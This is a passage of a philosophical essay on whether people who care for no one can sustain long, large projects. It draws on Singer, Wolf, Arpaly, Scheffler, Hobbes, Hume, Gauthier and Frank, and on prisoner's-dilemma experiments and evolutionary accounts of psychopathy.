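Singer acknowledges that he has proved little. "All this is speculative," he writes, and he invites readers to accept or reject it based on their own experience. Sugimoto (2012), in *Peter Singer and the “Why be Moral?” Problem*, finds that sentence in all three editions of the book, although the third replaces Levine with Gordon Gekko, the fictional financier in the film *Wall Street*. Many commentators read Singer as offering a reason to be moral that binds everyone, and object that an egoist can reply that he finds enough meaning in pursuing his own interests. Sugimoto thinks they have misread Singer, who is only recommending a way of life. One of Singer's models is the animal rights campaigner Henry Spira. When Spira learned that he had only months to live, he showed no sign of depression and said he had lived a good life doing what he wanted. He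 also insisted that he had done the work less from a sense of duty than because it felt good.

Singer concedes that psychopaths may be unable to get as much happiness from caring about others as they get from antisocial acts. He also allows that some people find collecting stamps "an entirely adequate way of giving purpose to their lives". He doesn't think either the psychopath or the stamp collector is irrational. Reflection may push people towards wider concerns, but it doesn't have to.

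Singer concedes more with the stamp collector than he seems to notice. Collecting can organise a person's life for decades, and it has nothing to do with anybody's welfare. If such a purpose is possible, a callous person could presumably have one too, and would need only a more ambitious project to have a large purpose.

### Three claims about caring and purpose

This argument mixes at least three claims. The first is that people have to care about others to care about anything beyond the moment. The second is that they have to care about others to want their lives to have meaning. The third is that their lives can't have meaning unless they care about others.

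Whether a life has meaning makes no difference to what it achieves. A conqueror who spends forty years subduing a continent has still subdued it, even if philosophers may judge his life meaningless. Caring about things beyond the moment does make a difference, because every long project requires it. Wanting one's life to have meaning can also help, by leading people to start something large and endure hardship to finish it. Philosophers have argued most about what gives a life meaning, but much of what they say also helps to test the claims about motivation.

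### Purposes that are not about people

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) argues that many of people's most important motives are neither selfish nor moral. A cellist may practise longer than is good for her because she loves the music, even though nobody else's welfare requires it. Wolf calls such motives "reasons of love". She thinks a life gains meaning when a person loves something worthy of love and actively engages with it.

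Wolf's test case is Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill forever. Richard Taylor imagined that the gods took pity on Sisyphus and put a substance in his veins that made him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this would give him a good life. Wolf replies that something would still be missing, because nothing ever comes of the work. She suspects that the happy Sisyphus is worse off in one respect, since he must be either deluded about stone-rolling or too dull to notice that it is futile.

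Sisyphus would nevertheless be extremely persistent, never getting bored or looking for something easier. Wolf objects only that his goal isn't worth having. Her account of reasons of love, however, does weaken Singer's argument, which moves from present pleasure to long-term self-interest and then to ethics, mentioning the stamp collector only in passing. The cellist's purpose lies outside herself but isn't a concern for anyone's welfare, and nothing suggests that she will outgrow it.

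The book version of the lectures, *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), includes a comment by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt about one of his students, a shy woman with a passion for horses. She began riding for fun, then entered competitions, studied the history of horses and chose her university for its riding team. Haidt calls this "vital engagement", which starts with absorption in an activity and grows over many years into a web of knowledge and relationships. He pointed out that her riding did nothing for anyone else, and he feared that Wolf would have to call it meaningless. Wolf thought this fear was unfounded, and *What Makes a Life Meaningful?* (Cahn and Vitrano, 2018) reports that Wolf agreed the student had found meaning.

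The horse lover is good evidence that a purpose can shape a life without benefiting anybody. But her interest began with a love of animals, and most of her close friends were what she called "horse friends", so we can't learn much from her about people who care for no one. Haidt thinks bonds like hers help people find meaning, because humans evolved to live in close groups and want to belong to something larger than themselves.

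If Haidt is right, callous people face a practical obstacle, because a passing interest usually becomes a lifelong one through relationships with other people. A teenager who likes horses finds a teacher, then rivals, then friends who expect to see her on Saturday, and she turns up even when the riding is going badly. A callous teenager would have the teacher and the rivals, but her friends' expectations would do less to keep her riding through a bad month. This seems a plausible account of how people normally take up long projects, but it doesn't rule out other ways.

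### Caring, wanting and putting up with pain

Harry Frankfurt's 1982 essay *The Importance of What We Care About* gives some support to the claim about caring beyond the moment. Frankfurt distinguishes caring about something from merely wanting it. A creature could want food, then warmth, then sleep, without thinking of itself as having a future. Someone who cares about a thing gains when it flourishes and loses when it suffers, and he has to look ahead. A person who cared about nothing would have one desire after another but no project, much as Cleckley described his patients. Singer sees support in those descriptions for Thomas Nagel's view that imprudent people fail to treat the present as one time among others.

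But Frankfurt sets almost no limits on what people can care about. It might be a person, a country, a tradition or an ideal. He imagines a man who cares about not stepping on the cracks in the pavement. Frankfurt thinks the man is making a mistake, because avoiding the cracks isn't worth caring about, but his caring still makes it important to him. So on Frankfurt's account, an agent needs to care about something to have a project, but it need not care about other people.

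Nomy Arpaly, in *Desire and Meaning in Life*, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. She thinks that caring about something is just desiring it intrinsically, or wanting it for its own sake. Everyone wants pleasure and wants to avoid displeasure, but some people also want certain things so much that they would still want them even if having them meant significantly less pleasure overall. Arpaly argues that when those things are present in a person's life, they make it meaningful to that person.

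One of Arpaly's examples is Joseba, who runs ultramarathons. He is often in severe pain, wins a race every few years and earns little money or fame, but he thinks it is worth it. Another is Marcia, who follows the Boston Red Sox through decades of heartbreak. When they finally win the World Series, she says it was all worth it, and the miserable seasons that follow don't change her mind. Arpaly denies that the joy of winning could outweigh the misery of all those years, because a brain can produce only so much pleasure at a time.

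Her test suits large goals well because anyone who pursues one for decades will probably go through long stretches when it brings more misery than pleasure. An agent who wanted only pleasure would then have good reason to quit. So a callous person will probably persist only if they want something besides pleasure strongly enough to suffer for it. Nothing in Arpaly's theory rules out such a desire, and Joseba's running, for example, has nothing to do with how other people fare.

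Arpaly does think that most people need company. She discusses two stock examples of a pointless life: Wolf's woman whose world revolves around her goldfish, and John Rawls's man who counts blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Wolf thinks these lives are meaningless because the activities have no objective value. Arpaly's explanation is that they would frustrate any ordinary adult, who wants some kind of relationship with other people and can't stand extreme monotony. She sees no reason to deny that someone with a very unusual brain could find meaning in counting grass, and compares such a person to respected academics who study prime numbers.

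Some callous people may also have little desire for company, which is a separate trait. A solitary obsession would leave fewer of their desires unsatisfied, so they might find it easier to be single-minded than a warm person who misses her children every evening she spends in the laboratory.

Arpaly also suggests a different diagnosis of people like Levine. She imagines David, who has always wanted to be rich, gets rich, and then feels that something is missing. Singer would say that David needs a purpose beyond his own interests. Arpaly thinks he was mistaken about what he wanted. Perhaps he expected money to end his worries, or perhaps he wanted respect from the neighbours who sneered at him as a child. Or he may have wanted love all along and neglected it. If so, his disappointment reveals little about someone who never wanted love.

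People can be just as wrong about their own selfishness. Another of Arpaly's characters, Claire, has been convinced by her economics classes that everyone, including her, is completely selfish. Yet she swerves into a tree to avoid hitting a child who runs into the road. Some high achievers who boast of having no feelings for anyone may also care about others more than they think.

### Wanting one's life to have meaning

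Wolf's explanation of why people want meaning seems at first to leave callous people out. She argues that people tend to look at their lives from the outside and want to approve of what they see. She connects this with their social nature and their wish not to be alone. Somebody who writes a poem or fights an injustice belongs, at least in imagination, to a community of people who could appreciate the work. A scorned artist may keep going by thinking that others will understand one day. Elsewhere Wolf argues that people who pursue only their own satisfaction act as though they mattered more than everyone else, which she calls "solipsistic or silly". Once they see this, they have reason to promote good beyond their own lives.

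Joshua Lewis Thomas, in *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?*, objects that this explains why people want good things to happen, but not why they want to bring them about themselves. He imagines two scientists, Andy and Beth, who compete for a single grant to find a cure for cancer. Either would succeed with the money, and the loser will never achieve anything significant. Beth wants only to relieve suffering, so she doesn't mind who wins. Andy wants a meaningful life, so he would want the grant even if Beth's cure would be cheaper and more effective. Similarly, an athlete who longs to break a world record would often rather nobody broke it than a rival did.

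Thomas concludes that wanting a meaningful life is self-interested. He thinks the desire comes largely from fear of disappearing without a trace. People know they will die, so they try to leave something of themselves behind in children, works of art or other achievements. A callous person can have this fear as much as a kind one, so if Thomas is right, people can want meaning without caring about anyone, and that desire could drive some very large projects.

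But Andy's motive would make him a bad choice to lead the effort to cure cancer. As long as he is the best scientist available, he and Beth will make the same choices. When a better scientist comes along, Beth will hand over the grant and Andy will keep it. He succeeds by his own standard if he finds a mediocre cure, but the larger goal suffers. Founders who refuse to step aside for more capable successors may have the same problem.

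Thomas probably overstates the contrast, since most people who want to cure cancer presumably want both the cure and a part in finding it. The wish for meaning may also matter less than he and Wolf suppose. In the book version, Arpaly points out that people who act for the love of art are thinking about art, not about whether their lives have meaning, and Wolf agrees. Someone can give forty years to a goal he loves without ever wondering about the meaning of his life.

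### If nobody came after us

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife*, asks how much people's projects depend on other people living after them. By "afterlife" he means the continued existence of humanity, not the survival of the soul. In his doomsday scenario, a person lives out a normal life, but the earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. In his infertility scenario, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, no more children are born. Nobody dies early, but humanity dies out with the people now alive.

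Scheffler expects few people to dismiss the doomsday scenario by saying, in words that IEET quotes, "I won't be around to experience it". Under doomsday, people might grieve for friends and children who would die young. The infertility scenario is more revealing because all their friends live out their lives, so any remaining distress must be about people who don't yet exist.

Scheffler conjectures that many activities would come to seem pointless. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists scientific and medical research, political activism, reforming institutions, improving infrastructure and protecting the environment among them. He thinks even art, philosophy, theoretical physics and the pleasures of food and sex might lose some of their value. Yet most people carry on happily knowing that they themselves will die. In this respect, he argues,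 the survival of humanity matters more to them than their own survival.

Several philosophers are unconvinced. Frankfurt replies that anything people value for its own sake, such as music or friendship, would keep its value even with no later generations to benefit. Wolf questions whether the approach of doomsday would weaken people's faith in what they do. *Scheffler's “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling* (Gray, 2017) argues that value and meaning could survive in both scenarios. Others suggest that enough worthwhile projects would remain to make up for the ones people lost.

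Scheffler also needs to explain why extinction within a century should be so much more discouraging than extinction in the distant future. Humanity will presumably die out one day in any case, and hardly anyone treats this as a reason to stop work. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, a boy gives up his homework because the universe is expanding, and the scene is meant as a joke.

The conjecture is also a guess about how people would feel, and they might react differently than they expect. IEET, which mostly sympathises with Scheffler, grants that some people would be indifferent. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* finds it understandable that people would be demoralised.

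These objections work better for activities whose value is complete in the present, such as playing a quartet, than for large, long-run goals. Nobody has much reason to begin a fifty-year programme of cancer research if there will be no patients at the end of it. So Scheffler is probably right about the goals that matter most to the question of effectiveness, and this is the best support for Singer's side. A person who cares about nothing that happens after his own death can plan only a few decades ahead. By seventy, he would have little reason to start anything that takes thirty years.

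But long projects need later people to exist, and someone can want that without caring how those people fare. A man who hopes to found a dynasty needs descendants and subjects, but he need not wish any of them well. Doomsday might dismay him as much as it would a cancer researcher. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife*, Frankfurt also questions whether the desire for humanity to continue is as altruistic as Scheffler implies, and suggests that people may have it simply because of natural selection.

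### Callous people with long projects

Suppose a mathematician doesn't care whether anyone else lives or dies, but has wanted for thirty years to prove a particular theorem. She has given up comfort and sleep for it. She uses other mathematicians' results as tools, and if she wants only to know the answer, doomsday after her death wouldn't trouble her. This description is consistent. She cares about something in Frankfurt's sense and passes Arpaly's test, so it is false that every possible agent must care about others to care about anything beyond the moment, though it may be true of most humans. However, the mathematician's goal is long-run but not large, since a proof may change nobody's life but her own.

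A ruler who wants to build a monument that will stand for five thousand years has a large, long-run goal. Building it will change the lives of thousands of labourers, whether or not he thinks about them. Scheffler's scenarios help to identify what he wants. If he would be content for the monument to stand in an empty desert after humanity had gone, he resembles the mathematician. If that thought spoils the project for him, he wants the monument as a way to get admirers.

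Anyone who wants lasting fame has to care what other people think, but need not care how they fare. According to ancient writers, a man called Herostratus burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus in 356 BC so that his name would survive, and it has. The desire for fame can also keep people at useful work for a long time. Arpaly describes a scientist who fails to find the cure she was looking for. If she wanted to be useful, she can take some comfort in having shown others which direction not to take, but if she wanted to be famous, she has gained nothing. While the work goes well, the two motives may be hard to tell apart. But a scientist who wants only fame has little reason to do work that will never bear her name, and a fraud that nobody discovers would serve her just as well as a real cure.

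Conquest depends on other people's opinions less consistently than fame does. A ruler who wants territory for its mines and harbours needs to care what the inhabitants think only if it affects his hold on the land. But he may also want people to submit and to know that they have submitted. In that case he cares what they think, as the fame-seeker does, though fear will satisfy him as well as admiration. Whether real tyrants were like this or believed in a cause is a historical question. Frankfurt holds that even Hitler could have had a meaningful life, and Arpaly reports this view with sympathy but doesn't try to settle the question. Whether or not such lives are meaningful, people can clearly organise their lives around monstrous purposes.

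Seeking fame therefore depends on wanting to be noticed, and seeking conquest often does too. Cleckley's patients probably had little of this wish, at least in any lasting form, since his criteria include a lack of shame and a general unresponsiveness to other people. Narcissists have a lot of it, so a callous person with a large ambition would probably be less like Max than like a narcissist with good self-control.

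An exchange on an internet forum illustrates how someone might seek status without much wish for approval. One commenter imagines an intelligent sociopath who finds plenty to do but nothing meaningful in itself, and who just wants a good time. Other people control access to many of the things he would enjoy, so he learns how to get them to grant it. He also finds people more entertaining than anything else, and he sees status as a score, so pursuing it draws him in much as a video game would. The other commenter suspects that people seek prestige mainly because they want approval, a motive he thinks is very weak in some sociopaths, and that the wish to dominate comes from a separate drive that may be strong in them. Both are speculating, so the exchange is not evidence for either account.

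It does suggest that such a person would keep playing only as long as the game amused him. He might spend ten years building a company if every year brought new opponents to outwit, then lose interest once it needed patient maintenance. Cleckley's patients threw away their jobs at a similar point. The callous mathematician would stay at her desk through the dull years because she wants the proof rather than entertainment. She cares no more about other people than the player does, so callousness can't be what makes him quit. Singer's argument works well against an agent who wants only to enjoy himself, but it does not show that everyone who cares for no one is like that.

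## The case that large goals need allies, and allies need someone they can trust

Almost every large goal requires help from people who can be trusted. The callous mathematician can prove her theorem alone, but a ruler who wants a monument needs quarrymen, engineers, treasurers and guards, and he needs most of them to keep their word when he isn't watching. So an agent who cares for no one might fail at a large goal because nobody will work with him for long.

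### Thieves who rob each other

Plato presents this argument as a reply to an admirer of tyrants. In the first book of the *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), the rhetoric teacher Thrasymachus says that a just man always does worse than an unjust one. The just man gets the smaller share when a business partnership ends, pays more tax on an equal estate, and, when he holds office, annoys his friends by refusing them improper favours. Thrasymachus adds that people despise and punish petty thieves but call a tyrant happy and blessed when he seizes the citizens' property and enslaves the citizens too. He concludes that injustice on a large enough scale is "a stronger, freer, and a more masterful thing than justice". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus* treats him as one of philosophy's two great examples of "the immoralist",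 who demands a good reason to accept moral limits and denies that anyone can give him one.

Socrates asks Thrasymachus whether a city, an army or a band of thieves could achieve anything if its members wronged one another. Thrasymachus admits that it couldn't. Socrates argues that injustice causes hatred and factions, and that people who hate each other can't act together. When villains do succeed at something, he says, they must have treated each other with some justice, or they would have robbed each other as well as their victims.

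Plato then has Socrates extend the argument to a single person, whose injustice supposedly sets him against himself so that he can't accomplish anything. Weiss explains in *Socrates and Thrasymachus on Perfect and Imperfect Injustice* that Socrates needs this step because the argument otherwise wouldn't apply to a tyrant who acts alone. But it is the weakest step, since a man can cheat all his neighbours without any conflict among his own desires. Socrates could have managed without it, because no tyrant enslaves a city alone. He has guards and tax collectors, who have to be able to rely on him and on each other.

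The argument proves less than Socrates wants. As Weiss points out, justice among the members of a gang makes the gang better at robbing other people without making the gang just. She adds that Thrasymachus never denied the value of cooperation. By "perfect" injustice he meant injustice on a huge scale, and Socrates wins by taking it to mean injustice towards everyone, including accomplices. A slave-trading company whose partners divide the profits honestly will probably outlast one whose partners embezzle, but the partners' honesty doesn't help the slaves.

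So an agent with a large goal has to be trustworthy toward the people whose help he needs, and can treat everyone else as he likes. He does not have to care about his helpers either. Thieves may share the loot fairly because each is afraid of the others.

### The Foole and the sensible knave

A clever cheat could accept everything Socrates says about gangs. He would cooperate as a rule and cheat only when it was safe.

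Thomas Hobbes describes a person he calls the Foole in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). The Foole accepts that breaking an agreement is unjust but thinks it may still be reasonable, especially when the prize would put him beyond other people's power. One of Hobbes's examples is an heir who murders his father to get the crown.

Hobbes replies that a reckless act doesn't become reasonable because it happens to turn out well. Where there is no government, nobody can survive without allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can join a group only if its members misjudge him, and he can't count on that. A usurper can't reasonably expect to succeed either, and if he succeeds, he teaches others to take the crown from him the same way.

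The point about usurpers should worry anyone who plans to seize power and keep it. The rest of the argument works best against a Foole who lets people know what he thinks. Hobbes says that a man who breaks an agreement declares his views by doing so, but that isn't true if he breaks it secretly. Other people's mistakes are also easier to predict than Hobbes allows, and the con man who empties the widow's bank account makes his living by predicting them.

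David Hume's version of the character, the "sensible knave" in his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), is more careful. The knave agrees that honesty is usually the best policy but thinks the wisest man "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". One secret fraud may add a good deal to his fortune without bringing down society. Hume admits that it would be hard to find an answer that satisfied such a man.

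Hume instead appeals mostly to happiness. He says that honest people enjoy peace of mind, while even successful knaves have given up their integrity for "worthless toys and gewgaws". *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* (2013) interprets Hume as arguing that justice is always in our own interest, because a life of modest wealth and cultivated tastes is more pleasant and more secure. Pigden, in *A 'Sensible Knave'?*, thinks that Hume's answer to the knave, without the rhetoric, is "none at all", since such peace of mind matters only to people who already care about being honest. On either reading, a knave who wants to build a monument can ignore the pleasures of a quiet life.

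He can't so easily ignore Hume's other point, about self-control. Knaves mean to cheat in moderation and in secret, but then they give in to an unusually tempting chance and lose everyone's trust for good. A person who wants to cheat only when it is safe has to judge the danger accurately just when he most wants to believe there isn't any.

Pigden finds a knave who manages this in Jane Austen's *Persuasion*. Mr Elliot is ungrateful, greedy and deceitful, and he ends up successful and reasonably happy. Pigden thinks Austen saw more clearly than Hume how rank protects people from the effects of their vices. A man who treats his equals and superiors decently can often exploit his inferiors without losing the trust of anyone he needs, which is the same gap in the argument that Weiss found in the band of thieves.

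### How far patience goes

A simple calculation shows when the knave should cheat. Suppose that a partnership is worth c to him every year, and that he gets one chance to cheat his partner and gain g. With probability d, the partner finds out and ends the partnership from the following year. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight he gives to a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. If the partnership ends, he loses δc + δ²c + δ³c and so on, which adds up to cδ/(1−δ). Cheating therefore pays if

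g > d·c·δ/(1−δ)

Suppose c is 1 and g is 5, so that cheating brings in as much as five years of partnership, and d is 0.3. A knave with a δ of 0.9 expects to lose 2.7 by cheating, which is less than 5, so he cheats. If his δ is 0.98, he expects to lose 14.7, so he doesn't cheat. The threshold is a δ of about 0.94.

Experiments support the general idea. Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) reviewed how people play repeated games in which each player can cooperate or cheat. They found that the theory is good at describing when people cooperate, but worse at predicting which strategies they use when a game has no fixed end.

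The formula has no term for kindness. A patient person who cares for nobody will keep his promises because of what he stands to gain later, and anyone who seriously pursues a long-run goal has to be patient. Callous people can also cooperate in practice, at least when others can see what they do. In *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026) had 60 male students play 40 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma for money. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they cooperate than if they both defect.

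About half the students came from the top quarter of scores on a psychopathy questionnaire and the rest from the bottom quarter. The high scorers were not significantly more likely to defect, although with so few players the experiment could have missed a real difference. The two groups also averaged almost the same score, 73.5 and 74 points. Steady cooperation would have earned each player 100, so the low scorers didn't sustain cooperation either. The high scorers were students with somewhat callous attitudes, not clinical psychopaths, but the result fits the calculation that callousness makes little difference when a partner can see every move and respond in the next round.

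Under the formula, a knave with a δ of 0.98 should still cheat whenever the risk of discovery is below about 10 per cent. If he cheats once a year at a risk of 5 per cent, each fraud looks like a good bet, but he has only about a one in five chance of getting through thirty years undiscovered. He may still come out ahead if he only wants money, but if he needs his allies for thirty years to finish the monument, he will probably lose them first. A careful knave would count the monument among his possible losses and cheat much less often.

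He also has to estimate the risk correctly. If he estimates it at 5 per cent and it is actually 20 per cent, his expected loss is 9.8 and the fraud was a mistake, though he may not realise this until his partner discovers the fraud.

If an agent's partners know that he keeps his word only while it benefits him, they will expect him to cheat when the prize is large, when nobody can check, or when the project is nearly over and he has little left to lose. They will pay for auditors and guards, or refuse to give him jobs that nobody can supervise. He can therefore lose allies just by being known as calculating, even if he has never cheated anyone.

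### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier bases his answer to the Foole on this disadvantage. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he asks what kind of person does best for himself, instead of whether a particular fraud would benefit him. A "straightforward maximiser" does whatever is best for himself on each occasion. A "constrained maximiser" keeps fair agreements with people he expects to keep theirs, even when he could gain by cheating them. If everyone could see what kind of person everyone else was, constrained maximisers would make agreements with each other and leave the straightforward ones out. A purely self-interested person would then have reason to become constrained.

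Real people can't read each other that well, so Gauthier works out how well they need to. In his example, a successful cheat gets 1 and his victim gets 0. Two people who cooperate get 2/3 each, and two people who don't deal with each other get 1/3 each. Let p be the chance that two constrained people recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained person fails to spot a straightforward one who has spotted him, and so becomes his victim. If a share r of the population is constrained, being constrained pays when

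p/q > 1 + 1/r

When half the population is constrained, p has to be more than three times q, but when only a tenth is, it has to be more than eleven times q.

The constrained maximiser doesn't have to care about anybody. Gauthier assumes that people take no interest in each other's interests because he wants to show that even such people have reason to keep agreements. A callous person who would never break a promise could be an excellent ally.

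Critics object that even if it is wise to become such a person, it may not be wise to act like one when a safe chance to cheat comes along. In practice, a self-interested person who sees that he would benefit from being constrained also can't become so just by deciding to, because he can change his mind when the chance comes. He needs something that will still stop him when he calculates that he would gain by cheating.

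### Feelings that are hard to fake

The economist Robert Frank thinks emotions make people trustworthy. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988) he imagines a talented cook and a shrewd manager who could open a restaurant together. The cook could take bribes from suppliers and the manager could steal from the till, and neither could catch the other. Partners who considered only their own gain would both cheat, or would foresee the cheating and never open. But two people who would feel too guilty to cheat could run a profitable restaurant, provided they could find each other.

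According to Mealey (1995), in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy*, guilt punishes a person for cheating, and friendship and pride reward him for cooperating, so his feelings push him towards his long-term interest even when it conflicts with his immediate interest. In this account, the feelings also show in his face, voice and manner, which he can't fully control, and other people use these signs to judge what he will do next. Frank calls such emotions "commitment devices".

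In the formula, guilt reduces g whether or not anyone finds out. If the partner with a δ of 0.9 would feel guilt equivalent to losing 4, he gains only 1 by cheating. That is less than the 2.7 he expects to lose, so he doesn't cheat. A sufficiently guilt-prone person wouldn't cheat even if there were no risk of discovery, which makes him valuable in the jobs where a knave is most dangerous.

Caring about others also saves people from having to work out when it would be useful to seem concerned. Real people are lazy, distracted and bad at estimating risks, so they would often miss those occasions, even if a perfectly rational planner might not. A manager who asks after an employee's sick child for strategic reasons has to remember to do it, whereas one who likes her staff asks without thinking about what she gains.

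Frank's theory also covers anger. Someone who will spend more pursuing a thief than the thief took is acting against his own interest, but thieves who know this about him will leave him alone. Callous people may have this kind of commitment, which protects them from exploitation, without the kind that gives others a reason to trust them. In the experiment by Balbuena and colleagues, the high scorers defected in 78 per cent of rounds after their opponent had defected, compared with 68 per cent for the low scorers.

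The weak point in this argument is that a cheat who can imitate honest feelings will attract partners too. Frank replies that the signs of these feelings are hard to fake, but, as *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* points out, natural selection would favour any cheat who learned to produce them. Mealey expects an arms race, in which people get better at spotting deception and cheats get better at hiding it.

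### Whether people can spot a cooperator

Frank tested his idea with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. Participants talked briefly, knowing they would then play a prisoner's dilemma, and afterwards predicted each other's choices better than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) repeated the main parts of the experiment three times, combined the results with all the other replications they knew of, and confirmed the finding.

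In the small-talk experiment, by contrast, students couldn't tell who would defect. They were strangers who chatted in groups of three and learned only afterwards that they would be playing the game. Perhaps conversation helps mainly when people know what is at stake, because they can then discuss the game, make promises and watch how others react. If so, people are detecting an intention to keep a particular agreement more than an honest character. That ability is still useful to someone negotiating a contract, but it is less than Frank's theory needs.

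Appearance alone helps people only a little in telling who will cooperate. Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024), in *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*, tested whether people can identify cooperators from still images of their faces, and found that facial cues play only a limited role. Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, filmed students just before they played a game. People around the world then guessed what the students would do, using videos, photographs or less information, and did better than chance.

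Under Gauthier's formula, judging other people better than chance isn't always enough to make being constrained worthwhile. Suppose that everyone independently judges others correctly 60 per cent of the time. Then p is 0.36 and q is 0.24, a ratio of only 1.5, and being constrained wouldn't be worthwhile even if nearly everyone else were constrained. If half the population is constrained, people have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time, and first impressions are probably not that accurate.

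But people rarely choose allies for a large project on a first impression. They have usually worked with them, or know someone who has. A knave can build a good record too, by behaving well when he thinks it matters. Over ten years, though, his colleagues will also see him when he is tired, when he thinks a junior clerk doesn't matter, and when he has misjudged who is listening. A person who likes his colleagues doesn't have to stay on guard at such moments. So the advantage of real concern probably grows with the length of the project, unless the knave can keep moving on to people who haven't heard of him.

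### Trust in people who refuse to sacrifice others

How a person reasons about harming others also affects whether people trust him. *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) reports five studies of this, using dilemmas such as the footbridge case, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. Participants learned that one person approved of pushing him, because five lives are worth more than one, and that another thought it was wrong.

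Participants rated the person who refused as more moral and more trustworthy. They also trusted such people with more money in a game where one player hands over a sum, the experimenter increases it, and the other player decides how much to give back. People who approved of the sacrifice made a better impression if they said they found the decision difficult.

This is a sensible way to choose a friend. Someone who would push a stranger off a bridge if the total benefit were large enough might do the same to you. But the studies measured whom people trust, and a dishonest person who knew this could say that he would never push anyone. Frank's signals are supposed to be hard to control, whereas anybody can give the approved answer to a dilemma.

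A leader has to persuade thousands of people who will never meet him, and they may want different things from a leader than from a friend. In 2021 Everett and colleagues asked nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries about leaders who took different sides in Covid-19 dilemmas. People had less trust in leaders who accepted harming some people to achieve a greater good (instrumental harm) and more trust in leaders who wanted to help everyone equally, including foreigners (impartial beneficence).

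So people object to leaders who are willing to use people, not to leaders who think about large numbers. This result doesn't count against a leader with strong moral concern but little fellow feeling, like the surgeon who works late for a patient she dislikes, but it does apply to Machiavelli's prince. A ruler who orders a few executions to prevent general disorder may be right that fewer people will be harmed, and still lose allies who wonder whether they will be next. Anyone who pursues a large goal will sometimes have to choose between the act that seems best at the time and the trust he will need later, so even a ruler who feels no pity has a reason to avoid cruelty.

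### Does psychopathy pay while it is rare?

If trust is so valuable, it is puzzling that psychopaths exist. Mealey, who calls them sociopaths, thinks they exist because other people trust each other. In a population of cooperators, a cheat who can fake the right feelings finds plenty of victims. As cheats become more common, people grow suspicious and cheats run into each other more often, so cheating loses its advantage. Their share of the population should therefore settle at a low level. Mealey estimates that 3 to 4 per cent of men and less than 1 per cent of women are sociopaths.

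Biologists call this process negative frequency-dependent selection. *The evolution of personality disorders* gives the example of coho salmon. Large males fight over females, while small males hide behind rocks and dart out to fertilise the eggs. The small males do well when they are rare, but once there are many they get in each other's way.

Mealey distinguishes two routes to sociopathy. Primary sociopaths are at the extreme end of an inherited range of temperaments and lack the social emotions. She expects them to make up a small, constant share of every society. Secondary sociopaths are less extreme and take to cheating because of how they grew up, so their numbers vary with conditions.

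Whether a stable minority of cheats can exist depends on what happens when two cheats meet. Suppose a cheat does better than a cooperator would by an amount a against a cooperator, and worse by an amount b against another cheat. The share of cheats in the population then holds steady at a/(a+b). For that share to be 4 per cent, b has to be 24 times a. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting even against another defector, so cheats would take over. Andrew Colman made this kind of objection in a 1995 commentary (abstract on PhilArchive). He argued that Mealey had chosen the wrong game, and that the theory needs something more like Chicken, in which two aggressive players do each other serious harm.

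The same balance could arise if everyone cheated 4 per cent of the time, rather than 4 per cent of people cheating all the time. Balbuena and colleagues prefer an explanation of this kind. If they are right, evolution has produced many people who, like Hume's knave, cheat some of the time, and the theory doesn't explain why some people lack the social emotions altogether.

Their own experiment supports Mealey only in part. After adjusting for the players' moves and opponents, they found that high scorers earned about half a point more per round, but that this advantage disappeared when two high scorers played each other. The theory predicts this pattern, but the two groups' actual earnings were almost equal.

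They then ran computer simulations in which strategies that earned more became more common. They based two of the strategies on how the high and low scorers had played. The third was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat started at 5 per cent of the population and drove out both others in all 50 runs. When the researchers replaced it with a sloppier version, which defected without provocation 15 per cent of the time and let 15 per cent of defections go unpunished, the high scorers' strategy won every run. No simulation produced a stable small minority of cheats. The high scorers in the experiment had defected without provocation slightly less often than the low scorers, so their strategy probably succeeded because it retaliated more, and the simulations provide little evidence about cheating.

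Another critic, Crusio (1995), argues in *The sociopathy of sociobiology* that Mealey's evolutionary reasoning is flawed and that she read too much into the genetic evidence. Crusio (2004) later argued that at least one other hypothesis explains Mealey's data equally well.

*Is it good to be bad?* (Ene, Wong and Salali, 2022) reviews the research since then and finds some support for Mealey, since psychopathy is uncommon and people with psychopathic traits are often good at seeming sincere. But the traits vary by degree, whereas Mealey's theory assumes a distinct type of person. Genes account for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation, but they seem to make people vulnerable to psychopathy more than they cause it directly. Some studies find that people with psychopathic traits have more children, and others find fewer.

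Ene and colleagues also ask how psychopaths would have fared for most of human history. Many hunter-gatherers live in camps of 30 to 40 people, depend on each other for food and childcare, and ostracise those who don't cooperate. A cheat in such a camp would soon have no one left to exploit who didn't know their reputation. No one has yet measured psychopathy in such a society, so the question is open.

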